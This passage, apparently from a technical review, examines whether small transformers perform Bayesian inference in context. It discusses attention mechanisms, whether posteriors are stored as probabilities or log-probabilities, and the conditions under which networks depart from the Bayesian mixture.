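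The two effects reinforce each other, so particular vectors come to serve particular positions. Agarwal and colleagues draw an analogy to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating which component produced each data point and refitting the components. The equations hold for any head of this kind trained with cross-entropy, whether or not its weights end up as posterior probabilities.

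Their simulation is also far from a finished posterior. A single head learned to predict a chain of eight symbols over 1,000 steps. The loss ended at 2.058 with ordinary gradient descent and at 1.970 with a tenfold learning rate for the vectors, compared with a best possible value of 1.829. The paper gives these limits in bits, but the figures fit natural logarithms, for which a uniform guess over eight symbols scores 2.079. On that reading, ordinary training closed 8 percent of the gap between guessing and the optimum, and the faster version closed 44 percent.

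### Voting directly on the answer

In some tasks, the hypotheses are the possible outputs. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, gave a two-layer transformer 32 labelled points, each with 16 coordinates, and asked which of two labels a new point should have. If the distribution of points for each label is known, the correct logit is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the new point is under one label than under the other. Evidence from different sources can then add up in the logit, because the two possible outputs are the two hypotheses.

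In the linear task, the two labels have equally wide clouds of points with different centres, and a random shift moves both centres together. The log-likelihood ratio is then linear in the new point. In the nonlinear task, both clouds are centred on zero and differ in width, so the ratio depends on the new point's squared distance from zero.

The network seemed to solve the two tasks differently. Chaudhry and Gadkari used the logit lens, which applies the final readout to the residual stream at intermediate layers. In the linear task, the result already correlated with the correct log-likelihood ratio partway through the network, and some first-layer heads wrote strongly along the direction that determines the output (cosine similarity above 0.7). In the nonlinear task, the correlation stayed near zero until the final output, and the first-layer heads' cosine similarity was below 0.26.

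The researchers suggest that each head contributes to the answer independently in the linear task, while in the nonlinear task the first layer prepares quantities such as the squared distance for later use. This fits what each task requires, since a sum of linear contributions can't produce a squared distance. They describe this evidence as correlational, and the head comparison uses one representative training run per task.

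The network's accuracy was 78.3 percent in the linear task, compared with 84.6 percent for an oracle that knew the true centres. In the nonlinear task it was 83.0 percent, compared with 84.0 percent for the oracle. Most of the gap in the linear task can be explained by errors in estimating the centres. The network has to estimate them from about 16 points per label, which limits even the best possible classifier to about 79 percent. The widths in the nonlinear task are much easier to estimate, because every coordinate of every point carries information about them. Chaudhry and Gadkari instead interpret the larger gap in the linear task as a sign that the network only approximates the linear rule.

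The accuracy of the network's rule in the linear task fell to 64.7 percent when the random shifts were three times as large as in training. A classifier that estimated the two centres from the examples would have lost almost no accuracy.

Attention also had to learn what to compare. When the researchers froze the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, at their random initial values, the network did no better than chance even after training.

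### Elimination and filtering

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report the closest match between a small transformer and an exact posterior in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They built tasks with a known posterior and too many possible cases for the network to memorise.

In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so the correct prediction for a new input gives each of them probability 1/5, an entropy of 2.32 bits. A six-layer transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states, and a header before the tokens gives the network that model's probabilities. A nine-layer transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits. Networks of similar size without attention had errors of 1.85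 bits in the first task and about 0.4 bits in the second.

The figure for the hidden Markov models should be treated with some caution. Another transformer of almost the same size, which the paper uses to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. The paper also reports an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018 between the whole distributions. These can't both be right, because Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.0074 at that divergence, though either figure would still mean a close match.

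Agarwal and colleagues say they demonstrate "filtering and elimination, not general Bayesian model selection". In the hidden Markov task, the header specifies the process, so only the current state is uncertain. The network averages over five states and doesn't have to weigh rival processes.

The layers before the readout have even less to compute in the mapping task. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, but averaging over all those that remain only requires ruling out the outputs that have already appeared. A network can do this by adding a large negative number to the logit of each used output and leaving the others equal. This is a product of experts in which each earlier pair rules out one output, and an additive readout can compute it without averaging probabilities.

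A smaller regression experiment in the same paper gives more evidence about mixtures. A four-layer transformer with a softmax over 41 bins predicted a number after six examples of a linear rule with three unknown weights. Its output was 0.034 nats from the correct distribution. As in the regression task of Zhu, Oermann and Cho, a log-linear pool weighted by the posterior would leave out the uncertainty about the rule's weights, and it would be roughly 0.1 nats or more from the correct distribution. So the layers before the network's ordinary softmax output supplied at least part of the difference between the log-linear pool and the correct mixture.

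### What removing parts reveals

Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages in the mapping task. The first layer sets up a separate direction for each possible input, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. Some of the evidence comes from ablation, removing a part of the network and measuring the damage. Removing any one of the six layers raised the entropy error more than tenfold. Among individual heads, one in the first layer mattered far more than the rest.

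Ablation shows that the trained network depends on these parts, but not what they compute. Later layers are trained to use the output of earlier ones, so removing a layer can ruin a prediction even if that layer did nothing resembling elimination. The simple veto described above would need only one attention layer, so the damage from removing any of the six does not mean that the task requires six steps.

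The evidence for the separate directions is weak. In the first layer of the mapping network, the vectors that attention compares had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.052. Random vectors in 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, not the 0.082 that the paper gives, so the difference is small. In the hidden Markov network, which has 256 dimensions, the measured average was 0.061 and the expected value for random vectors is 0.050, so its vectors were less separate than random ones.

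For the last stage, the researchers point out that attention outputs lie along a smooth curve ordered by posterior entropy. In the mapping task, however, the entropy of the correct prediction for a new input depends only on how many pairs have appeared. The curve is therefore also ordered by position in the sequence, and a network could produce it just by tracking position.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained linear probes to estimate the posterior's entropy from the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer, then tested the same probes after it. The estimates improved most after the MLP layers. The researchers conclude that attention mainly moves information to where it is needed, while the MLPs do most of the numerical updating. This is consistent with the Mess3 network, where attention adds up evidence and the MLP supplies the nonlinear part of the update. But different posteriors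 can have the same entropy, so a better entropy estimate does not necessarily mean a better posterior.

The clearest result about attention concerns length. Agarwal and colleagues trained another hidden Markov network without attention in its top two layers and tested both networks on sequences longer than the 20 steps used in training. The average errors were as follows, in bits:

| Steps | Full network | No attention in the top two layers |
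|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The full network's error grew smoothly beyond 20 steps, which the researchers take as strong evidence that it learned a recursive update that works at any position. But the network could produce this result without carrying out 50 updates in a row. With transition probabilities as random as these, a token's influence on the belief typically falls by more than half at each step, so a calculation over the last several tokens would come close to the exact posterior at any length. The network without late attention also predicted well at 20 steps, so late attention is not essential for approximating the posterior at the training length. It helps keep the calculation stable at positions the network has never seen in training.

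## Is the posterior stored as probabilities or as log-probabilities?

No experiment has settled this. Linear probes recover posteriors as probabilities in several small networks, while theoretical arguments and one set of interventions support log-probabilities. Most processes researchers have used make the two forms hard to tell apart. The answer would show where a network performs the nonlinear computation that a Bayesian mixture requires.

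### What each form makes easy

If the residual stream holds the posterior as probabilities, a linear map can average the hypotheses' predictions. For the coin with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the probability of a 1 is 0.2 + 0.6w, where w is the posterior probability of the higher bias. If the stream instead holds L, the log-odds of the higher bias, the network first has to compute w = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). With more than two hypotheses, it needs a softmax over the log-weights.

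Log-weights make updating easier, because each 1 adds 1.39 to L regardless of its current value, whereas the change in w depends on the current value of w. Probabilities are more convenient for summing over alternatives. If a network tracks both who wrote a text and what mood that person is in, the probability of a writer is the sum of the joint probabilities of that writer and each mood. Computing the same sum from log-probabilities requires exponentiating each one, adding the results and taking the log.

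The form of the next-token prediction is a separate matter, since the readout needs log-probabilities whichever form the posterior had in earlier layers.

The form of the posterior in the final vector also affects how predictions combine. If the part of this vector that the readout uses were exactly linear in the posterior probabilities, and the normalisation scale were fixed, each logit would be a posterior-weighted sum of one number per hypothesis. The predictions would then combine as a log-linear pool.

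A mixture's logits can be close to linear in the log-weights instead. In the earlier example, hypothesis A gives a token a probability of 0.001 and hypothesis B gives it 0.9. While B's posterior is between 1 and 50 percent, the token's log-odds under the mixture rise by about 0.96 for each unit increase in B's log-odds. The relation weakens once B no longer contributes most of the token's probability.

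### Linear directions from matched log-odds

One argument that the posterior is stored as log-probabilities starts from the softmax. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a combination of yes-or-no concepts. In its example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes the concept of royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token may be "king" or "queen".

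The log-odds between two tokens equal the dot product of the context's final vector with the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors. Suppose that, in each context that leaves gender open, every pair of tokens that differ only in gender has the same log-odds. Then each of those context vectors has the same dot product with "king" minus "queen" as with "man" minus "woman", so the two differences point the same way within the space those context vectors span.

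This condition holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for language in general, so they also give an argument from contexts that do determine the concept. In those contexts the wrong token should have probability zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds towards infinity. For a simplified version of the loss, they prove that gradient descent then aligns the differences for one concept.

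In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine similarity between such differences was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a text also aligned better with matching token pairs than with unrelated ones, though less closely than in the simulations.

These results provide little evidence about a posterior over rival hypotheses. In the model that Jiang and colleagues analyse, each combination of concepts corresponds to exactly one token, so the posterior over combinations is the next-token distribution and the network has nothing to average. The cosine similarities also measure only the direction of a concept, and would be the same whether positions along that direction stood for probabilities or their logarithms.

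### Log-posteriors of concepts

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, make a more direct claim: a language model's final vector is approximately a linear function of the log-posteriors of the concepts behind the text. Their model does include a mixture. A combination of concepts z generates both the context x and the next token y, so the correct prediction averages over z. If y depends on x only through z, then

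$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid y) \log P(z \mid x) + \sum_z P(z \mid y) \log P(y \mid z) - \sum_z P(z \mid y) \log P(z \mid y, x).$$

The first sum is linear in the log-posterior, and the second does not depend on the context. The third depends on the context in a nonlinear way, so the proof has to remove it. The theorem has three conditions:

- The unembedding vectors vary enough that the logits determine the final vector.
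- The context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts.
- The distribution of concepts given the next token is nearly the same for every token.

When one hypothesis is nearly certain, the linear and log-linear pools usually agree, except on tokens that an unlikely hypothesis strongly favours, and the last condition excludes those tokens. With equal priors on A and B, the example token and any other token give distributions over the two hypotheses that are 0.91 apart in total variation distance, where the maximum is 1. When B's posterior is 0.01, the condition requires a distance far below 0.34. The theorem therefore does not cover the contexts in which a mixture differs clearly from a log-linear pool.

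Another problem with the proof is that it discards the third sum using a lemma that is stated and proved for the first. If the lemma holds, differences between tokens in the first sum vanish, and so does the theorem's log-posterior term, leaving a final vector that hardly depends on the context.

Liu and colleagues also used the theorem to build an extraction method, which they trained on the final vectors of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. But it encourages sparsity in approximately exponentiated features, on the grounds that few concepts have a high probability at once.

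To evaluate the features, the researchers trained a linear classifier for each of 27 concepts, such as "verb to past tense", and correlated its logit with the best-matching feature. The correlations were about 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.60 to 0.70 for standard sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the new features often did better, but not by a statistically significant margin.

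This suggests that the method finds concept directions well, but it doesn't test whether the posterior is stored as log-probabilities. The classifier's logit is linear in the final vector by construction, whether that vector stores probabilities or log-probabilities. The evaluation also exponentiates the features before correlating them with the logits, so if the features were log-posteriors, it would be comparing probabilities with log-odds.

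### Counting evidence with the final normalisation

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence that a trained network stores the posterior as log-odds. The data consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token shows the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two show the values of its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three "contexts" the group belongs to. Each context has its own six tokens.

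When the effects come first, the network has to infer the cause. If the matching probability is 0.8, a single effect gives odds of 4 to 1 for the matching value, two agreeing effects give 16 to 1, and two that disagree give even odds. Each agreeing effect therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds. Each network had one held-out context, in which it was never trained to predict the cause after both effects. The researchers trained 45 networks, 15 for each choice of held-out context. Each had two layers, a 16-dimensional residual stream and 4,051 parameters.

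In every network, only one of the two attention layers was useful, and its attention weights depended only on position. It roughly averaged the vectors of the tokens seen so far. One direction in this average encoded which value of the cause the effects favoured. But the average of two agreeing effects is no larger than either one, so this direction held only the sign of the evidence (plus, minus or zero).

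The final normalisation supplied most of the missing strength. Each token's vector contains a part that identifies the variable (the cause, the first effect or the second effect). Measured from their average, these three parts sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. After two effects, this large part of the residual stream is half as long as after one, so the vector's length reflects the number of observations. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, and the log-odds for the cause grow.

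In the held-out context, the log-odds were right after one effect but too small after two agreeing effects. The stream shrank only 67 percent as much as in the other contexts. Mohammadpour and Franke trace the difference to many small misalignments between components. The networks therefore applied the method to a context they were not trained on, but less accurately.

The researchers then edited the residual stream just after the useful attention layer by adding multiples of the step that one effect normally produces. After one effect, each step shifted the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than the correct amount. After two effects, each step's shift was larger by about the factor expected from the normalisation.

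These edits are needed to identify the scale because the direction takes only three values on ordinary inputs. For a matching probability of 0.8, these values correspond to either log-odds of −1.39, 0 and 1.39 or probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both sets are evenly spaced, so a linear probe would fit them equally well. One step above the highest value would take the log-odds to 2.77, a probability of 0.94, while the same step in probability would give 1.1, which is impossible.

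The cause is itself a possible next token, though, so its log-odds are also the logits used in the readout. The same is true of Chaudhry and Gadkari's classification networks, where the hypotheses are the two possible labels. Those networks' logits correlated only weakly with a similarity-weighted average of the example labels. This rules out simple label averaging, but earlier layers could still store the posterior as probabilities.

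The prediction of the other effect is a better test, because it is a mixture over the two values of the cause. If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.9, then after one effect is seen, the other has the same value with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. A log-linear pool would give 85 percent. When Mohammadpour and Franke edited the belief about the cause, the prediction for the other effect changed approximately as Bayes' rule requires, and most accurately in this context. They did not compare it with a log-linear pool, but their method could be used to make that comparison.

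### Evidence for a probability code

The strongest support for probabilities comes from hidden Markov models, where linear regressions recover belief states closely, including distinctions that do not affect the next token. But the scale found can reflect the choice of probe. A linear regression onto the posterior fits probabilities as a linear function of the activations, whereas a linear classifier trained to name the hypothesis fits log-probabilities that way, because it ends in a softmax.

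*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies the first approach to dice, regression and Markov chains. It approximates each hidden state by an average of task vectors, using nonnegative weights that sum to one, and compares those weights with the exact posterior. This method assumes that the posterior is stored as probabilities.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies transformers that predict sequences from a set of Markov chains. Swapping an internal "task vector" showed that the prediction relies on what this vector conveys about the chain. The paper compares how well the vector serves as a posterior over chains and as a summary of how often each pair of tokens occurred, and concludes that it represents the posterior. But the decoder for the chain was trained as a classifier, so its success does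 not imply that the vector holds probabilities rather than log-probabilities.

The attention head that Piotrowski and colleagues found in networks trained on the three-state process Mess3 appears to add up evidence in probability space, but the same vectors fit a logarithmic reading. In their main example, a single A changes the three state probabilities from equal values by 0.267, −0.133 and −0.133. The log-probabilities of A under the three states differ from their average by 0.732, −0.366 and −0.366, which are the same numbers multiplied by 2.75. Because length in activation space has no fixed unit, this difference in scale can't distinguish the two readings.

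The head's output could therefore be a sum of fading log-evidence, which the next layer would turn into a belief with something like a softmax. The table shows the resulting belief in the first state:

| Tokens so far | Sum read as probabilities | Sum read as log-weights | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.733 | 0.735 |
| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.788 |
| A, B | 0.347 | 0.314 | 0.316 |
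| A long run of As | 0.926 | 0.852 | 0.818 |

The logarithmic reading comes closer to Bayes' rule in every row and can never produce a negative probability. The network may still not use it, because the MLP could compute some other function of the same sum. But the closer fit means that we cannot determine from the geometry after attention whether the posterior is stored as probabilities or log-probabilities.

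The ambiguity comes from Mess3's symmetry. If three states instead gave a token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the middle probability would be below the average probability, but its logarithm would be above the average logarithm. The two codes would then require vectors pointing in different directions.

### How one vector can carry both

A final vector that is linear in the belief state can still produce logarithmic logits. The vector may encode the belief state and the log-probabilities in different directions, or the probabilities may vary so little that their logarithm is nearly linear.

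The narrow range matters a great deal in Mess3. In Piotrowski and colleagues' main example (x = 0.15, with each state emitting its own token 60 percent of the time), the next token is A with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 from the first state and 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.26 from either of the others. The observer averages these values, so every prediction for A lies between them.

Over that range, a straight line can approximate the logarithm to within 0.023 nats, an error of about 2 percent in the probability. If the predictions were spread evenly, a linear function of the probability would explain 99.4 percent of the variance in its logarithm. A good linear fit is therefore no evidence for one over the other. (The belief itself varies much more, from 0.09 to 0.82, so this version could distinguish posterior probabilities from log-posteriors.)

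The version that Shai and colleagues used gives predictions between 0.11 and 0.77. Over that range, the best straight line is off by up to 0.22 nats. In that network, the belief triangle is visibly distorted along the directions that control the output. Emneby and colleagues found that these directions differ from the ones that best decode the belief.

The distortion may come from the logarithm. Little more than a linear map remains before the output, so directions that fully control the prediction have to encode the tokens' log-probabilities. If they encoded nothing else, the best linear map from them back to the belief would have a squared error of about 0.003, summed over the three states. Emneby and colleagues found similar decoding errors for such directions, 0.0032 and 0.0040. If their figures are averages over the states rather than sums, the comparable prediction is only about 0.001,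 and the logarithm would explain part of the distortion. They fitted probes only to probabilities, so they did not test this explanation.

Their results are weaker evidence for a separate store of probabilities than they may seem. Ordinary regression put 91.5 percent of its squared weight on a single direction, but that direction's variance is only about 10⁻¹⁸, so it contributes almost nothing to the decoded belief. The directions that control the output already account for at least 97 percent of the belief's variance, so other directions need to supply only the small remainder that makes the fit nearly perfect.

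Processes whose next-token predictions do not determine the belief provide better evidence that belief and prediction are separate quantities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* includes one such process, called Wing, which has three hidden states and two tokens. In the main version, one token has probability 0.397 from the second state and 0.01 from either of the others. The logarithm is far from linear between 0.01 and 0.397, and the first and third states give the same next-token prediction, so the prediction cannot distinguish them.

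Linear probes on language models reading such sequences recovered the belief, the next-token probabilities and their logarithms about equally well. For Wing, the probes recovered the belief better than a linear regression from the correct probabilities or log-probabilities could. The models' activations thus contained both the logarithms required for the readout and information about the belief that was missing from the next-token prediction.

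To test the order of computation, the researchers also fitted probes for the log-probabilities at every layer, then edited the belief at one layer. When the edited layer was past roughly the first third of the network, the log-probabilities decoded at later layers usually matched the new belief, except in the Gemma models. This is consistent with a network that computes a belief first and takes logarithms later.

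However, the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so most edits change both. In another experiment, the researchers changed the belief while keeping the current prediction fixed, and later layers still carried the change. They could not establish whether this change affected predictions beyond the next token. Their main comparison also has no probe for the logarithm of the belief itself, so it doesn't show whether the models store the posterior as probabilities or as log-probabilities.

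### A test that would separate the two forms

A decisive experiment needs a posterior that ranges from well below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. Tasks that stay fixed throughout a sequence would provide this, because evidence about them accumulates. The hypotheses should be less symmetric than the states of Mess3. Some should also make the same prediction for the next token but differ on later tokens, so that a probe cannot recover the posterior from the next-token prediction.

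Researchers could then fit one regularised probe to the posterior probabilities and another to their logarithms, at layers well before the readout. They would have to compare the probes' accuracy on unlikely hypotheses as well as overall. In the example with A and B, raising B's posterior from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the token about five times as likely under the mixture. A probability probe with a typical error of 0.02 could miss this change.

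Next, they could edit the activations. Suppose that moving a certain distance along the belief direction raises B's posterior from 0.01 to 0.1. If the direction represents probability, moving the same distance again should raise it by another 0.09, to 0.19. If it represents log-odds, the odds should grow by the same factor of 11 again, which takes the posterior to 0.55. The resulting probability of the token would also reveal how the network combines the hypotheses' predictions:

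| Form of the posterior | Bayesian mixture | Log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 17% | 0.6% |
| Log-probabilities | 50% | 13% |

The edit itself could cause problems, because moving the final vector in a straight line moves the probabilities along a curve. Halfway between the predictions of A and B, the edit would give the token a probability of 8.7 percent instead of the arithmetic average of 45 percent.

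Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that representations feeding a softmax have a natural geometry that reflects the distributions they produce. They propose dual steering, a method for editing concepts with linear probes, and prove that it changes the target concept while changing others as little as possible. In their experiments, it made edits more controllable and stable. An experiment on whether the posterior is stored as probabilities or log-probabilities could use both dual steering and straight-line edits, so that a poor result would not simply reflect the choice of path.

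No published study appears to have run the whole test. Mohammadpour and Franke edited a belief and measured log-odds, but their hidden cause was also an output token. Emneby and colleagues edited beliefs but did not fit a logarithmic probe. The study of large language models compared probabilities with log-probabilities for the next token, but not for the posterior.

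## When do transformers depart from the Bayesian mixture?

Transformers depart most clearly from the Bayesian mixture when the context resembles nothing in the training data, and when training covers so many tasks that the network behaves as if its prior were broader than the set of training tasks. Most of these departures are evidence against exact posterior weights or against a particular assumed prior. None shows that the network doesn't average over hypotheses, and a log-linear pool would explain very few of them.

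### When no hypothesis fits the context

A Bayesian predictor is misspecified when none of its hypotheses describes the process that produced the context. Its posterior still usually settles on the single hypothesis closest to the true process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *A Research Question* points out that this can be a poor choice, because an average of several hypotheses may fit better than any single one.

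In the note's example, a symbol makes up either 1/3 or 2/3 of every training sequence, but half of the test sequence. Each occurrence of the symbol doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and every other token halves them. In 100 test tokens the two counts typically differ by about eight, which gives odds of 256 to 1 for whichever hypothesis is ahead. The mixture then predicts almost exactly 2/3 or 1/3, which costs 0.084 bits per token compared with the correct 1/2. Equal weights on the two hypotheses would cost nothing. (Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth here, so the lead can change. With a true share of 0.55, the posterior would eventually settle on 2/3.)

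Training hardly constrains what a network does with such a sequence, because sequences this rare have almost no effect on the training loss. Exactly 50 occurrences in 100 tokens come up about once in 4,500 training sequences, and exactly 500 in 1,000 tokens less than once in 10²⁷. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position* that training loss does not determine how an autoregressive model behaves on sequences that are rare in training. A network could therefore match the mixture on ordinary contexts and behave quite differently on these.

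### Slower collapse

*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers on prompts from outside the training distribution. The transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to collapse onto a single component of the training mixture. The paper compares this to tempered Bayesian inference, which may do better than exact inference when the model is misspecified.

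A tempered posterior raises the ordinary posterior to a power and rescales it:

$$P_\tau(h \mid x_{1:t}) \propto P(h \mid x_{1:t})^{1/\tau}.$$

Here τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary posterior, and a higher temperature makes the posterior flatter. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) describes the technique for posteriors over a network's weights, and *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) defends it on the grounds that every model is misspecified to some degree. The same formula applies to hypotheses about a context.

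In the example, a temperature of 4 reduces odds of 256 to 1 to 4 to 1. The prediction becomes 0.6, and the excess loss falls from 0.084 to 0.029 bits. But a fixed temperature only delays the collapse, because the tempered odds return to 256 to 1 once one count leads by 32 instead of 8.

A transformer might temper its posterior by using the wrong token count when it scales attention's average of the evidence up to a total. If it multiplies by a quarter of the correct count and the hypotheses start out equally likely, it computes the posterior at a temperature of 4. If the multiplier stops growing in long contexts, the posterior may never concentrate on one hypothesis. Researchers could test this conjecture by measuring how the strength of the evidence in the activations grows with context length.

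A tempered mixture still averages the hypotheses' probabilities, so slower collapse is evidence only against exact posterior weights, not against a mixture. A log-linear pool would not explain the slower collapse better. With the exact posterior weights, it also predicts 0.665 in the example, and when the hypotheses disagree more strongly, it tends to suppress the unlikely one more than the mixture does.

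### Combinations that no hypothesis allows

Ujváry and colleagues also found that transformers can generalise compositionally where the Bayesian posterior is undefined. The posterior is undefined when every hypothesis gives the context zero probability, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. Tempering does not fix this, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Suppose every training sequence is either ascending letters or descending digits. A prompt of descending letters is impossible under both hypotheses, but a network that had learned "letters or digits" and "ascending or descending" as separate choices could still continue it sensibly.

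The experiments on factored beliefs showed that small transformers often keep separate beliefs about separate parts of a process, so such a network would not need to learn an unusual mechanism. One set of components could rule out digits, another could rule out letters that come later in the alphabet, and the readout would add their contributions. This is a product of experts, so additive combination explains the behaviour here better than a mixture over the two training hypotheses.

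A mixture over all four combinations of symbols and order would make the same prediction. The result therefore counts against one assumed set of hypotheses, and a Bayesian could explain it by enlarging that set. Ujváry and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that no generalised Bayesian inference based only on the training data would add the missing combinations, because nothing in the data supports them. The preference for them must come from the architecture or the training method. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, an abstract on the same kind of experiment, suggests that the networks learn general algorithms as well as fitting the training mixture.

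Other experiments found smaller departures. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) trained small networks with small budgets on unlimited artificial data, and their behaviour closely matched the true posterior in most scenarios.

### Ambiguous contexts

A transformer can also fall short of the Bayesian mixture because the context leaves many hypotheses open. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) introduces MetaHMM, a set of artificial sequence tasks for which the exact Bayesian prediction is computable. Transformers of different sizes performed poorly when the context was highly ambiguous. Feder and Urbanke's networks likewise had larger gaps at intermediate lengths, where the posterior was still split among hidden encodings.

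The MetaHMM study proposes turning a trained model into a Monte Carlo predictor that infers the task separately from predicting the token. The predictor averages predictions over sampled tasks, which gives a linear pool computed outside the forward pass. Preliminary results showed large improvements on ambiguous contexts.

This departure is the most relevant to the choice of pool. A log-linear pool also does worst when the posterior is divided and the hypotheses disagree, so it could produce the same pattern of errors. Inaccurate weights or a network too small to track many hypotheses at once could also produce it. The improvement from sampling fits all of these explanations, so only a token-by-token comparison with both pools could distinguish them.

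### Too many tasks to memorise

The best-known challenge to the Bayesian account is *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained transformers on linear regression with eight input variables and up to 16 examples per prompt. They took the rule for each prompt from a fixed list, which they had drawn from a normal distribution. The list had between a few rules and about a million.

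Two Bayesian predictors served as references. The first has the list as its prior and averages the listed rules, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. It has the lowest possible training loss. The second has the full normal distribution as its prior, which makes it equivalent to ridge regression. It is the best predictor for new rules from the same distribution.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer closely matched the Bayesian mixture over those rules and did badly on new ones. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per rule brought the transformer closer to the mixture when the number of rules was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the mixture would have had a lower training loss.

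To test whether the network had memorised the rules imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues replaced each rule in the prior with a small cloud of similar rules, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new rules. The transformer still did better than the resulting Bayesian predictor. Insufficient training did not seem to be the reason either, because training a smaller network four times as long left its threshold unchanged. The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ rules as the number of inputs went from 8 to 32, even though the number needed to cover the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

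Ridge regression is the posterior mean under a normal prior, although the title calls this learning "non-Bayesian". The networks departed from the mixture over the training tasks and approached a mixture over a much larger set. So the result is evidence against one assumed prior. It also limits the argument that training pushes networks towards the optimal mixture, since these networks ended up near a different one.

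The network outputs only a mean, as in Panwar and colleagues' regression task. This mean is the same under both pools, so the experiment provides no evidence about log-linear pooling.

### Weights set during training

Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation for why networks adopt the broader prior. They call the mixture over the training tasks the memorising predictor, M, and the mixture over the whole distribution of tasks the generalising predictor, G. A network's prediction is then

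$$\sigma(\eta)\,M + (1 - \sigma(\eta))\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta},$$

where σ converts the log-odds η into a probability and N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower M's loss is on the training data. The last term is a penalty for M's greater complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. (Each complexity is raised to the power β before taking the difference.)

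Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, M's advantage in loss can exceed the penalty, and the network shifts to memorising. With more tasks, M has a longer list to store and a smaller advantage, so the shift happens later. If the two predictors become nearly identical on the training data, the shift may never happen.

The formula has only three free parameters (α, β and γ) for each set of training runs. Across 72 combinations of settings, its predictions had an average R² of 0.97 with the networks' outputs in linear regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task and an agreement of 0.92 in classification. Wider MLPs had a smaller fitted complexity penalty, which is consistent with larger networks memorising more.

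Wurgaft and colleagues dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' claims because, in the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks slowly moved towards the memorising predictor (M). The disagreement may come partly from their different measurements. Raventós and colleagues measured the distance to the generalising predictor (G), while Wurgaft and colleagues compared the distances to both. If a network's distance to G falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and its distance to M falls from 1.5 to 0.95, it has come closer to G in absolute terms but has moved towards M on the relative measure.

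This account preserves the Bayesian description of each predictor and explains the choice between them as a reasonable compromise between fit and simplicity. However, it does not show that the network weighs the two predictors in context. Suppose M and G have equal weight after training, and M gives a particular context 100 times the probability that G does. A Bayesian unsure which predictor to trust would raise M's weight to about 0.99. In the formula, M's weight stays at 0.5 because η depends on training, not on the context.

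The outer average is therefore a linear pool with fixed weights, and only the averages inside M and G are Bayesian mixtures over the context. A network that worked this way would depart from the exact Bayesian weights whenever the context favoured one predictor. The close fit is only moderate evidence that networks work this way, because one predictor dominates except at intermediate amounts of training and numbers of tasks. The fit also does not favour a linear pool over a log-linear one, which the researchers did not test.

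### The martingale test

Another test uses exchangeability and doesn't require knowing the prior. Observations are exchangeable if their order does not affect their joint probability, as with repeated tosses of one coin. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if its distribution is a Bayesian mixture of processes with independent, identically distributed observations.

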